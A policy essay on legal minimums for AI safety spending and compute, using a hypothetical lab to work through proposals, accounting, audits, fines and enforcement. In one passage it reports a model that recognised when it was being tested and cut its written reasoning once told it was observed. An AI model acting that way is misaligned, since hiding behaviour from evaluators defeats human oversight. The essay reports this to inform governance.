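Economists usually advise governments to set a standard and let each company find the cheapest way to meet it. A spending minimum regulates how much money goes into safety work rather than what the work achieves, so a company could comply and still achieve little. Supporters think that risk is worth taking for AI, at least until somebody knows how to write a good standard.

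### Why regulate spending

Safety research, meaning work intended to make AI systems less dangerous, often helps people who didn't pay for it. Suppose a method for catching deceptive models would cost $100 million to develop, and would save each of five leading laboratories $60 million in expected losses and the public another $500 million. The method is worth $800 million in all, but a laboratory that developed it alone would spend $100 million to save $60 million. If the five split the cost equally, each would pay $20 million and gain $40 million overall. But each would gain even more if the other four paid for the research and published it, because it could then use the method for free.

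Inspectors can't do much about this. They can fault Larkfield for skipping a test that exists, but hardly for failing to invent one.

In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, written for ARI, Haykel makes the same diagnosis but proposes a voluntary tax credit. A developer that spent more on safety research than the year before, published its findings and kept a public safety framework could claim 25 percent of the qualifying spending. The $100 million method would then cost Larkfield $75 million, still more than it would gain. The credit would have to exceed 40 percent to change the decision. The incentive in Haykel's own example is weaker. A company that spends $40 million gets $10 million of tax-exempt income, which saves it $2.1 million at the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent. One advantage of the credit over a floor is that a company with no good safety projects can decline it.

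Safety research is also easy to cut, because the chips that run safety experiments can train the next model instead. Say Larkfield has 12,000 chips on a 90-day training run and adds 2,000 from its safety team. The run now takes about 77 days. Everyone in the company can see that the run finished almost two weeks early, but nobody outside can see that the company cancelled safety experiments to save that time.

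Companies have said openly that their precautions depend on what rivals do. Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A legal minimum would remove some of the pressure to relax precautions, because it would apply to rivals too. In an economic model that quevivasbien summarizes in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, every dollar a developer spends on safety is a dollar less for performance, and performance decides who is ahead. If one developer has 30,000 chips and another has 24,000, and both must use a quarter of them for safety, the first still has 25 percent more chips than the second for everything else.

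Nobody knows what a safe model has to do, which is the hardest problem for any rule other than a spending minimum. A law can require an elevator cable to hold several times its load because engineers can calculate the load and test the cable. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described AI risk management as in its infancy. Safety tests may also be getting less reliable. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that safety researchers were testing it. When they told the model that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less reasoning. The testers said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

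Lawmakers can set a spending minimum without defining a safe model, and the money would fund research that might one day produce a definition. Karnofsky instead concludes that, alongside heavy investment in research, companies should try out rough safety practices early and keep revising them, because he thinks research alone could take decades to mature. His argument supports more spending but doesn't show that the law should fix the amount.

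A spending rule can also avoid a perverse incentive that standards create. If strict duties begin when a model becomes dangerous, a company has a reason to conclude that its model isn't dangerous yet. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, Karnofsky explained that the old commitments had put pressure on staff to understate what the company's models could do, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. A spending minimum that applies at all times doesn't create this incentive, but one that starts at a certain level of capability does.

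The unexplained federal order against Anthropic in June also makes official abuse a concern. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a rule about compute shares would bind all frontier companies equally, so officials could not easily use it to punish one they disliked. The group, which forecasts AI development, would prefer a limit on risk, such as less than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. But independent assessors would have to estimate that chance, and nobody could prove that their judgment was biased, whereas a false report of chip use is easier to expose.

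### The proposals and their numbers

In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent academics asked AI companies and governments to devote at least one third of their AI research and development funding to safety and ethical use. Insurance Journal reported that the group included a Nobel laureate and three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. They set no condition that had to be met first, so the minimum would have applied at once.

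Larkfield spends about $4 billion a year on AI development, so a minimum of one third would be about $1.3 billion. Bengio's reason for urgency was that AI was progressing much faster than the precautions. That supports a large increase in safety spending, but it supports a quarter or a half as well as it supports a third. "Ethical use" is a broad category, and Larkfield might meet part of the target with work on fairness, which is worth doing but would not stop an agent from breaking into someone's servers.

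AI Futures Project published its plan in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter on pacing AI development. The plan divides up all the compute a company uses, including what it uses to serve customers. At least 70 percent would go to outside customers and at least 25 percent to "transparent" safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capabilities research, which makes models more capable. With 30,000 chips, Larkfield would use at least 21,000 for customers, at least 7,500 for safety research and at most 1,500 for capabilities research.

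Transparent research means that the company publishes its results and nearly all its code, or gives the compute to outside safety nonprofits. If Larkfield used its safety chips to improve its own products, it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would share the benefit. The group still assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would.

The plan's full shares would apply from about the time of the "Automated Coder", when companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. The group's members give median dates for this between 2027 and 2030. They want a pilot immediately, with a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent. They justify the 5 percent as low enough that they would not mind if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. The 25 percent is an example, paired with the customer minimum to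 balance safety against feasibility.

They also concede that any constant share has a serious weakness. It slows development most while models are still relatively weak, but the extra time would be more valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI systems could help more with the research.

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 19 November 2026, proposed a minimum of 25 percent of compute for safety by the time models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research organization Epoch AI uses this index to combine many test results into one number. The minimum share would rise further as models improved. The post's title doesn't specify whether the 25 percent is of all compute or only of research compute.

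The author took the 25 percent figure from nuclear power. Lower-bound estimates often put safety at 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs, and 25 is the midpoint. But most of a reactor's safety budget goes to concrete, steel and backup equipment whose purpose engineers understand well. An AI laboratory would have to spend much of its safety budget finding out what to build, and the cost of a reactor can't be used to estimate how much that would take.

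The figure of 205 points comes from comparing two disasters. The post puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from a 2026 hack of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, at $3 to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. The author assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points. Going from 169 to 205 adds 36 points, or 7.2 doublings, which multiplies the damage by about 147. A $4.8 billion hack would then become a $700 billion disaster.

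The author admits that this is heavily simplified. The assumption about doubling comes from an old relationship between the index and the length of the tasks that models can complete, and a model that can complete tasks twice as long need not be twice as dangerous. If danger doubled only every 10 points, the same method would put the threshold at 241. The floor would also begin late, just before the level of about 210 points at which AI Futures Project's forecasting model places AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. The author defends the floor as a modest demand that companies might accept and that would set a precedent.

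### Who would give up the compute

If Larkfield has to give more compute to safety, it must take that compute from its customers or from capabilities research. Suppose it now uses 50 percent of its compute for customers, 45 percent for capabilities research and 5 percent for safety. A legal minimum of 25 percent for safety would require another 20 percentage points. If Larkfield takes these from customers, their service becomes slower or scarcer, but the next model arrives on time. If it takes them from capabilities research, the next model is late, which gives the safety team longer to prepare for it.

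*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of where a regulator should get compute for safety research during a "takeoff", a period of very rapid AI progress. The regulator tries to reduce the chance of a catastrophe while limiting both the service that customers lose and the delay to each new capability. Taking compute from capabilities research makes the takeoff last longer. If customers would gain a great deal once it ended, waiting would hurt them more than losing some service now, so it is better to take the compute that serves customers. If they would gain less, it makes sense to take some from capabilities research as well.

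In Gan's main calculation, moving compute from customers to safety, with more moved early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Of the rules Gan tested that also cut capabilities research, the best lowers the chance by no more than one additional percentage point. These results assume that more safety compute produces knowledge that prevents disasters, which is what a skeptic would question.

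The AI Futures plan wants to slow capabilities down, so it sets a 70 percent minimum for customers, which largely rules out taking the compute for safety from them. Gan's results suggest that a government could set only a safety floor, let the next model arrive on schedule and get most of the reduction in risk. But if safety research is less productive than Gan assumes, the extra time from slowing capabilities will matter more, and a floor met with compute taken from customers doesn't provide any.

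Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate a less drastic cut to capabilities research than the one in the AI Futures plan. In their example, capabilities research takes 66 percent of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20 percent with one. Under the slowdown, customers get 51 percent, which leaves 29 percent for everything else, including safety.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would not impose a fixed share now. If automated AI research crossed a threshold of severe risk, they would give companies incentives to move resources from the most dangerous research to safer work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that slowing development would do more good than harm, so they want the government to prepare for a slowdown without committing to one. Larkfield would lose nothing if the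 danger never appeared. But the government would have to recognize in time that the threshold had been crossed, and it would have had no practice at moving compute.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July 2026. Research compute excludes the chips that serve customers, so safety's share of the company's total compute must have been smaller. A figure from a single week can also be misleading. If Larkfield's safety team uses 600 of 10,000 research chips, its share is 6 percent. If a new training run adds 5,000 chips the following week, the share drops to 4 percent, although the safety team still uses 600 chips.

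In August, OpenAI's Sam Altman said "We've shifted a lot of compute", in an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi. In September, OpenAI said it had moved 5 to 10 percent of its compute to safety. Outsiders can't work out safety's total share from that figure without knowing how much compute it had before. A company can also move compute back after an alarming summer has passed.

In August OpenAI introduced a system that monitors its riskiest work and adds about 20 percent to the computing power that work uses, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* warns against reading this as a fifth of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. If Larkfield monitored work that used 3,000 of its 30,000 chips, the monitoring would need another 600, or 2 percent of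 the total. A legal minimum for all safety spending might count those 600 chips, but a minimum for safety research would not, because monitoring protects current systems and doesn't necessarily show anyone how to build safer ones.

Anthropic's latest figures are for staff. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment (making models behave as intended), security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws. The delay is fairly persuasive evidence of effort because it is costly. But 100 people would be 10 percent of a technical staff of 1,000 and 2 percent of a staff of 5,000, and some of them will do ordinary computer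 security that a bank would also need.

The table converts the proposals and the reported shares to a common base. It assumes that Larkfield uses half its compute for customers and half for research of all kinds, and that it divides its money the same way.

| | Stated share | Share of what | Share of all Larkfield's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Hinton and others, 2023 | At least one third | AI research and development funding | About 17 percent |
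| AI Futures Project, pilot | 5 to 20 percent | All compute | 5 to 20 percent |
| AI Futures Project, full plan | 25 percent | All compute | 25 percent |
| ptd | 25 percent | Compute | 25 percent, or 12.5 percent if only research compute counts |
| Anthropic, one week of July 2026 | About 6 percent | Research compute | 3 percent |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 5 to 10 percent moved | Compute | 5 to 10 percent, or 2.5 to 5 percent if only research compute counts, plus whatever safety had before |

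On these assumptions, a laboratory in Anthropic's position would have to multiply its safety compute by more than eight to meet the full AI Futures plan, but by less than two to meet the lowest pilot. A 5 percent floor would therefore mostly stop companies from cutting back on safety compute, while a 25 percent floor would make frontier laboratories a different kind of company.

Anthropic and OpenAI each made their own measurements and decided what counted as safety. If Anthropic used a broader definition than OpenAI, its 6 percent could represent less of the work the public cares about. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report their compute shares regularly and third-party auditors to verify them before anyone imposes limits. Neither company's chief executive appears to have asked for a floor in his recent legislative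 proposals, judging by Mathur's account of Amodei's five principles and OpenAI's June blueprint. Amodei's principles include independent testing and embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with access like an employee's. These evaluators could check compliance with a spending floor if Congress decided to add one.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to that.

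The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a share of only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It also set no timetable. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

Suppose Larkfield had made the same promise when it had 30,000 chips. At 20 percent every year, the safety team would get 6,000 chips for four years, or 24,000 chip-years. At 5 percent, it would get 1,500 chips, or 6,000 chip-years over the four years. Larkfield could also reach 6,000 chip-years by providing 300 chips for three years and 5,100 in the fourth. If the company had grown to 300,000 chips by then, even the 5,100 would be only 1.7 percent of its compute.

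About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The company set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers request extra "flex" capacity in between, but executives routinely refused the team's flex requests too. The team did publish research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

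Kahn's sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about when the shortage of compute started. One said it had existed from the beginning, while five said it got worse after November 2023. That month Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted as a board member to fire Altman, who returned within days. The sources said Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute, and he never came back to work. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports the anonymous accounts.

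OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Later in 2024 it wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work across the whole company over a "multi-year period", and that it was still upholding it. If so, chips used by any safety team would count, and giving Superalignment too little compute would not have broken the promise. That reading is strained, because OpenAI made the pledge while introducing that team. But outsiders had no records to refute it, because OpenAI had never published how much compute it had secured, what it counted as safety or how much it had delivered.

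Employees who knew more had reason to keep quiet, because departing staff had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested shares if they criticized the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company would fix it.

Even with the records, it is hard to see who could have enforced the promise. No regulator had adopted it as a rule, and the team it was meant for could only appeal to the executives who were refusing its requests. OpenAI's reputation suffered, but by then the team was gone. The four years don't end until July 2027, so the company could still say that most of the compute is yet to come. A statute with the same wording would have let an attorney general sue, but a judge would still have had to choose between readings that differ by a factor of four.

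## How inspectors could measure and enforce a spending floor

OpenAI's 20 percent pledge had at least three possible meanings, and nobody outside the company had the records to check whether it met any of them. A legislature that wanted to make such a promise binding would have to specify what a company counts, what total the percentage is taken from, and which work qualifies as safety. Inspectors would then need records, a way to check them, and a penalty large enough to matter to a very rich company.

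A simple version of the rule compares safety work with all research:

S ÷ (S + C) ≥ f

Here S is the company's safety work, C is its capabilities research, and f is the minimum share that the law sets. If f is 25 percent, the company must do at least one unit of safety work for every three units of capabilities research.

### Money, compute or staff time

A spending floor set in money counts everything a company might buy for safety, from chips to security guards, and accountants know how to audit it. But a large developer buys computing in bulk and divides it among its teams, so it has some choice in how much of the cost to assign to safety. In its IPO filing, Anthropic described its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". It didn't disclose how it splits the cost between training, research and serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing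 shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If Larkfield charges its safety team $3 for an hour on a chip, a million hours cost $3 million. If it charges the $6 that an outsider would pay at short notice, the safety budget doubles even though the team runs no more experiments.

Compute is harder to inflate than spending, because the price accountants assign to an hour of chip time doesn't change the number of hours used. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that inspectors could measure compute by operations per second, memory or the connections between devices, and that only a few companies have enough of it to need monitoring.

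Chips differ in power, so someone has to convert them to a common unit, such as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. Suppose Larkfield gives its safety team 3,000 old chips and uses 7,000 old ones and 4,000 new ones for capabilities research. The safety team has 21 percent of the chips, but only 15 percent of the computing power if each new chip does the work of two and a half old ones.

Measuring only compute also leaves out work that people do without chips. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, point out that data written by people is expensive but takes no computing, while machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot. They propose seven accounting principles for laws that apply only above a certain cost or amount of compute, including separate thresholds for the two. They weren't writing about spending floors, but a floor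 has the same problem. If the law counted only compute, Larkfield would get no credit for biologists who design tests by hand. If it counted only money, Larkfield could pay a large safety team and leave it short of chips, much as people close to OpenAI's Superalignment team described. A floor on compute, with a smaller one on money, would address both problems.

Staff time is the weakest measure because AI now does so much of the work. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the value of Anthropic's own use of its model Claude, at the prices it charges customers, passed its monthly spending on staff in April 2026. That value grew more than 250-fold between January and September. The comparison exaggerates a little because it uses list prices and leaves out pay in shares. Still, an engineer who directs a thousand AI agents counts the same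 in a headcount as one who directs none. Larkfield could satisfy a staffing rule by hiring 200 safety researchers and assigning all its AI agents to employees who do other work.

### What the total should include

Dean and Larsen illustrate their method for measuring compute with an imaginary company. Suppose it is Larkfield.

| What the chips do | Share of all compute | Place in the rule |
|---|---|---|
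| Capabilities research | 64 percent | C |
| Other research | 4 percent | S |
| Safeguards that watch for misuse | 4 percent | Outside |
| Serving customers | 19 percent | Outside |
| Serving customers, where the company later trains on the results | 2 percent | Outside, though arguably C |
| Idle | 7 percent | Outside |

"Other research" here means research with very little effect on capabilities. Some of it may have nothing to do with safety, so counting all 4 points as safety work is generous to Larkfield.

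Safety then takes 4 percent of all Larkfield's compute but 5.9 percent of its research compute (4 ÷ 68). A floor of 25 percent of research compute equals 17 percent of all compute, so Larkfield would have to move 13 percent of its compute, or 3,900 of its 30,000 chips, from capabilities research to safety. Capabilities research would shrink by about a fifth. If the floor were 25 percent of all compute, as AI Futures Project proposes, Larkfield would have to move 21 percent, or 6,300 chips.

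With the larger base, inspectors need not separate research from customer service, but the share changes whenever the company gains or loses customers. If Larkfield bought another 10,000 chips to serve new customers, safety would fall from 4 percent of all compute to 3 percent, even if its research budget did not change. Safety's share of the research base would stay at 5.9 percent.

The 2 points that Larkfield later trains on are hard to classify under a research base. When a programmer pays to use Larkfield's model, the computing is customer service, but if Larkfield trains its next model on a record of the session, the same computing has also served research. Counting those 2 points as capabilities research lowers the safety share only slightly, to 5.7 percent, but a company that relied more on such records could dispute a much larger amount.

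Leaving research out of the total is a more serious problem. Casper and colleagues' first principle is to count everything a developer spends on making a model, including failed attempts and any models it trains to teach other models. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which V3 had learned a good deal. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended counting only the full training run and leaving out discarded branches. Casper and colleagues think this would create loopholes. If Larkfield's final training runs took 20 of its 64 points and it counted nothing else as capabilities research, its safety share would rise from 5.9 to 16.7 percent.

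Larkfield could also meet the floor honestly without doing any more safety work. If it cut capabilities research from 64 points to 12 and used the freed chips to serve customers, its 4 points of safety work would be 25 percent of research. People who mainly want a slowdown would be content with that. A legislature that mainly wanted more safety research would also have to require a minimum number of chip-hours for it.

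The rule must also set the period over which Larkfield has to reach the required share, since a big training run lowers its share for as long as the run lasts. If the floor applied every two weeks, the safety team would have to grow and shrink with the training schedule. If it applied to a yearly average, Larkfield could put off most of the safety work until the model was on sale. A three-month average with a lower minimum for every two-week period would reduce both problems.

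### Which work counts as safety

Dean and Larsen count research as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. They admit that they can't define this crisply and that there are many borderline cases. They think the exact wording isn't very important, as long as a company can't use the compute for non-capabilities research to make its models much more capable.

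The definition of safety spending can determine whether a spending floor requires a company to change anything. Suppose 10 of Larkfield's 64 points go to research that serves both safety and the product, such as teaching models to follow instructions more reliably. A more reliable model is less likely to delete files without being asked, and it is also a better product. A looser definition would let Larkfield count those 10 points as safety work, and might also let it count the 4 points for safeguards.

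| What counts as safety | Safety points | Total points | Safety share | Points still to move for a 25 percent floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only research with little effect on capabilities | 4 | 68 | 5.9 percent | 13 |
| The same, plus safeguards | 8 | 72 | 11.1 percent | 10 |
| The same research, plus mixed research | 14 | 68 | 20.6 percent | 3 |
| All of these | 18 | 72 | 25 percent | 0 |

Under the loosest definition of safety spending, Larkfield already complies without reallocating any chips. If legislators spent months debating whether to set the floor at 20 or 25 percent but let companies choose the definition, they would have neglected the more important decision.

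Casper and colleagues would let developers leave an activity out of their counts if its only purpose is to reduce risks to society and it doesn't also make the model more capable. Examples include removing child sexual abuse material from training data and testing for national security risks. The developer would have to write a rigorous justification that an auditor could check. Under a spending floor, the same test could determine which projects count as safety spending. Larkfield would have to show that a project only reduces risk before counting it, and any doubtful project would still count as capabilities research.

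A strict test gives Larkfield no credit for mixed research, some of which may be among its most useful safety work. If mixed research received half credit instead, Larkfield's share would be 13.2 percent. But someone would have to choose the fraction, and every company would argue for a higher one.

Under the plan from AI Futures Project, auditors would mostly avoid the question by checking whether a company had published the work. A company could withhold code that reveals a model's architecture, and safety researchers could ask an auditor for permission to withhold more, but the auditor would make sure that any advance in capabilities became public. The group acknowledges that a company may keep its best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, and that the experiments may then reveal less about the models the company runs.

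The group's second option would let companies keep the research private. Auditors would confirm that it was safety research and estimate how much the company gained from any insights into capabilities, and regulators would adjust the floor to account for that gain. If a fifth of Larkfield's safety compute in effect went to better products, the floor would have to rise from 25 to about 31 percent to deliver the same amount of safety work. Larkfield's researchers would prefer this to publication, but auditors would have to make an estimate that experts in the same laboratory might disagree about.

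The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants CAISI to write guidelines on dividing resources between capabilities research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. It doesn't propose to make them binding. The guidelines would still be a good way to test a definition of safety spending, since companies could classify a few hundred real projects and compare their answers before any fines depended on the result.

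### The log and the report

Dean and Larsen propose that each company log everything its chips do. An entry for a research job would give the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time, the owner, and the code and data. It would also link to any jobs or AI agents the job started, and to the agent, if any, that started it.

Suppose a Larkfield researcher runs 2,000 chips for ten hours to find out whether a model conceals its reasoning. The log records 20,000 chip-hours under her name. If an agent then launches a second job that turns her results into training data for the next product, a reviewer can follow the link between the jobs and count the second as capabilities research.

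Entries for customers' use record the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the company trains on that text. They include a transcript unless the company has agreed not to keep the customer's data. Entries for monitoring jobs link to the work they monitor.

Larkfield has to account for every chip-hour, either in an entry or as idle time, which includes breakdowns, spare chips and new equipment that isn't running yet. Its 30,000 chips provide 10.08 million hours in two weeks. If the entries and the idle time add up to only 9.5 million, 580,000 hours are missing, which is more than the 403,000 that its safety research used. Some figures will have to be estimates. For example, Larkfield may not know how much computing an outside supplier needed to answer its queries. Casper and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate based on the price if the company explains it in an itemized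 report.

After the company converts its chip-hours to a common unit, AI systems and human reviewers sort the research jobs into capabilities and everything else. The company might publish each category's share of the total every two weeks, along with its method, its conversion rates for chips, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

The company would also describe perhaps 30 of the projects it had classed as having little effect on capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. This test takes little work. If a tenth of the compute in that category belonged in capabilities research, there would be a 96 percent chance that at least one of the 30 descriptions covered a misplaced project. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be 45 percent. But readers would have to recognize the misplaced project from the company's own description.

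Dean and Larsen would first add the report to the safety framework that California already requires, then move it to financial disclosures or a law with larger penalties. They think executives who faced real liability would check their figures much more carefully.

Neither of the other disclosure proposals would give inspectors all the numbers they need. IFP wants companies to publish how they divide their compute between training, other research and customers, but opposes requiring this by law. California's expert panel would require developers to disclose the compute they use to automate AI development, CalMatters reports. That disclosure would cover part of C but none of S.

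### How accurate the check would be

Next, an outside auditor, ideally one the company can't choose or dismiss, verifies the report. Executives might lie in the report, or employees might mislead the executives. Even if everyone is honest, the penalty for spending less than the floor gives everyone who labels projects a reason to count borderline ones as safety.

Employees could make up for some of this. AI Futures Project thinks interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them strongly might be enough if the penalties were harsh, though it would prefer auditors with the access of a privileged employee. California's panel would extend the state's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, some of whom may have run the chips. IFP thinks enforcement within one country may already be feasible without new technology, because companies fear legal action.

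Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. (This figure is unrelated to the 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic reported spending on safety.) They don't claim this accuracy for the basic method, which they consider too weak to verify a slowdown. The figure is a forecast, so the first real audits might do worse.

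The effect on a floor depends on whether the 6 percent error is a share of the reported safety work or of all compute. Suppose Larkfield reports the required 17 points of safety work. If the error is 6 percent of that figure, Larkfield may have done only 16 points, which is 23.5 percent of its research and close enough for most purposes. If the error is 6 percent of all its compute, it may have done only 11 points, or 16 percent of its research.

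With the larger error, inspectors could still verify a drastic slowdown, in which capabilities research might fall from 66 to 20 percent of compute, but a low safety floor would be almost impossible to check. The smallest pilot that AI Futures Project suggests is 5 percent of all compute, so the error could be larger than the entire requirement. For a 25 percent floor, a regulator could demand a safety margin, but to be sure of 17 points Larkfield would then have to report 23, and an honest company would have to do extra safety work because its rivals might cheat. A fairer rule would make a company that narrowly misses the floor do the missing work in the next period, and reserve fines for large shortfalls and false reports.

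### How large the fine must be

The largest developers spend far more on research than Larkfield does. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If a developer with a research budget of $10 billion a year spent 5.9 percent of it on safety, it would spend about $590 million. A 25 percent floor would require $2.5 billion, about $1.9 billion more.

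If inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting the shortfall, the fine must exceed $3.8 billion, twice the shortfall, for obeying the law to be cheaper. If the chance is 20%, the fine must exceed $9.6 billion.

This calculation assumes that the company loses a full dollar for every dollar it moves to safety, which is only roughly right. If the company got 40 cents of benefit from each dollar of safety work, it would gain $1.1 billion by underspending, and a fine of $2.3 billion would be enough. If each dollar of capabilities research earned two dollars and safety work earned nothing, the fine would have to be about $7.6 billion.

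Existing penalties are far below these amounts. None of them applies to a spending floor, but they show what legislators have been willing to set. A company that filed 26 false reports in a year could owe $76 million at the highest rates in New York and Illinois, about a fiftieth of the $3.8 billion needed in the example, and $26 million in California. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $46 billion a year, according to Tom's Hardware, so the EU's cap of 3 percent of turnover would come to $1.4 billion. The company in the example would save more than that by ignoring the floor, so it would come out ahead even if the Commission were certain to find out. The EU cap would reach $3.8 billion only for a company with revenue of about $127 billion.

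A legislature could instead set the fine as a multiple of the shortfall. A fine of three times the shortfall would deter underspending whenever the chance of detection was above one in three. The fine would also grow with the company, and small errors would bring only small fines.

The fine could be smaller if the company also had to do the work it skipped. A company that was caught would then pay both the fine and the $1.9 billion it had tried to save, so with a 50% chance of being caught, any fine above $1.9 billion would be enough to deter it. The work would be late, though, and research on how to control a model is worth less after the company has replaced that model.

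### Ways to impose the floor

Companies could agree on a spending floor among themselves, but American competition law is an obstacle. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could see an agreement to hold back capabilities until safety research catches up as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions offer only partial protection. If a statute sets the floor, each company can comply without making a deal with its rivals.

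The toughest legal method is to make the floor a condition of a license. Larkfield couldn't start its next training run until an auditor had confirmed that it met the floor in the previous period. A delay of a few weeks costs a frontier developer a great deal, so no one would need to calculate a fine. But stopping a company over a shortfall of one percentage point would be absurd when the audit may be off by more than that. Legislators would also have to create a licensing system first.

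An inspector's remedial order would be more precise. Suppose inspectors find that Larkfield's safety team skipped its tests for deception because it had too few chips. They could order the company to give the team 2,000 more for six months. Such an order responds to a problem inspectors have found, and a judge can review the reasons for it. But it doesn't help with research that nobody has thought of yet, which was the main argument for a floor. It also lets officials choose a different number for each company, which revives the fear of political punishment that a uniform share was supposed to remove.

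Under a ring-fenced budget, Larkfield would set aside the required chips for its head of safety at the start of each quarter, and other executives could not take them back. This is aimed at what happened at OpenAI, where executives could turn down the safety team's requests. Inspectors could check it fairly easily by looking at who has the authority to assign the chips and whether anyone else has used them. If the team couldn't use all its chips at once, it could lend them to other teams and get the hours back later. Larkfield could still replace its head of safety with someone more accommodating, so the law would have to require the company to report a dismissal and explain it to its board.

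With a levy, the company would pay into a public fund, and the government would use it to fund safety research. At 5 percent of a $10 billion research budget, one company would contribute $500 million a year, about six times the $84 million that IFP recommends as a minimum for CAISI. Inspectors would still have to measure the research budget, but they wouldn't have to decide which projects were about safety. A public fund could also publish everything it paid for, which would solve the problem of each laboratory waiting for the others to do the work. But outside researchers would need access to frontier models, and a legislature short of money might spend the fund on something else.

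California's panel has proposed a small surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a public computing service, and not specifically to safety. On a $5 million audit, a 10 percent surcharge would raise only $500,000. Larger taxes on the industry face opposition in principle. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* found that experts from across the political spectrum tended to favor a tax code that treats AI like any other business. Supporters of a levy could reply that it would help pay to reduce a danger that these companies in particular create.

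Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a 25 percent tax credit that would pay companies to raise their safety spending instead of compelling them to. The group began promoting it to Republicans in March 2025, and the Treasury and the tax authorities would run it, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). Axios judged that lawmakers would accept incentives more easily than new AI rules, in which Republicans had almost no interest.

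If the company with the $10 billion budget raised its safety spending from $590 million to $2.5 billion, a full 25 percent credit would be worth $625 million. That is about a third of the extra cost, so the company would still have to pay the remaining $1.3 billion itself, for work it had chosen not to do. But if the credit applied to all qualifying spending and not just the increase, a company that raised its safety budget by $1 million could collect nearly $150 million for work it was already doing. The qualifying topics include bias and data privacy, so the definition would be at least as loose as the loosest one in the table. According to Tom's Hardware, research costs are the main reason Anthropic makes an operating loss. A company without taxable profits gets nothing from a tax credit until it has some, unless the government pays the credit in cash.

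A cap on research compute would avoid the problem of defining safety. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard limit on the total compute that a company may use for research. Larkfield now uses 20,400 chips for research. Under a cap of 15,000, inspectors would only have to distinguish research from other uses of chips. But Larkfield could cut all 1,200 of its safety chips before reducing capabilities research. Adding a 25 percent floor would require Larkfield to use at least 3,750 chips for safety if it used all 15,000.

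For a floor without a cap, the most practical arrangement is probably to let a company either set aside the required share for safety or pay the shortfall into the public fund. A company with no worthwhile safety projects could then pay instead of inventing some. Only a false report would bring a fine, set at several times the shortfall. Inspectors could introduce the logs and reports a year before the floor took effect, to learn how large the errors were before any money depended on them.

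## What inspections have achieved in other high-risk industries

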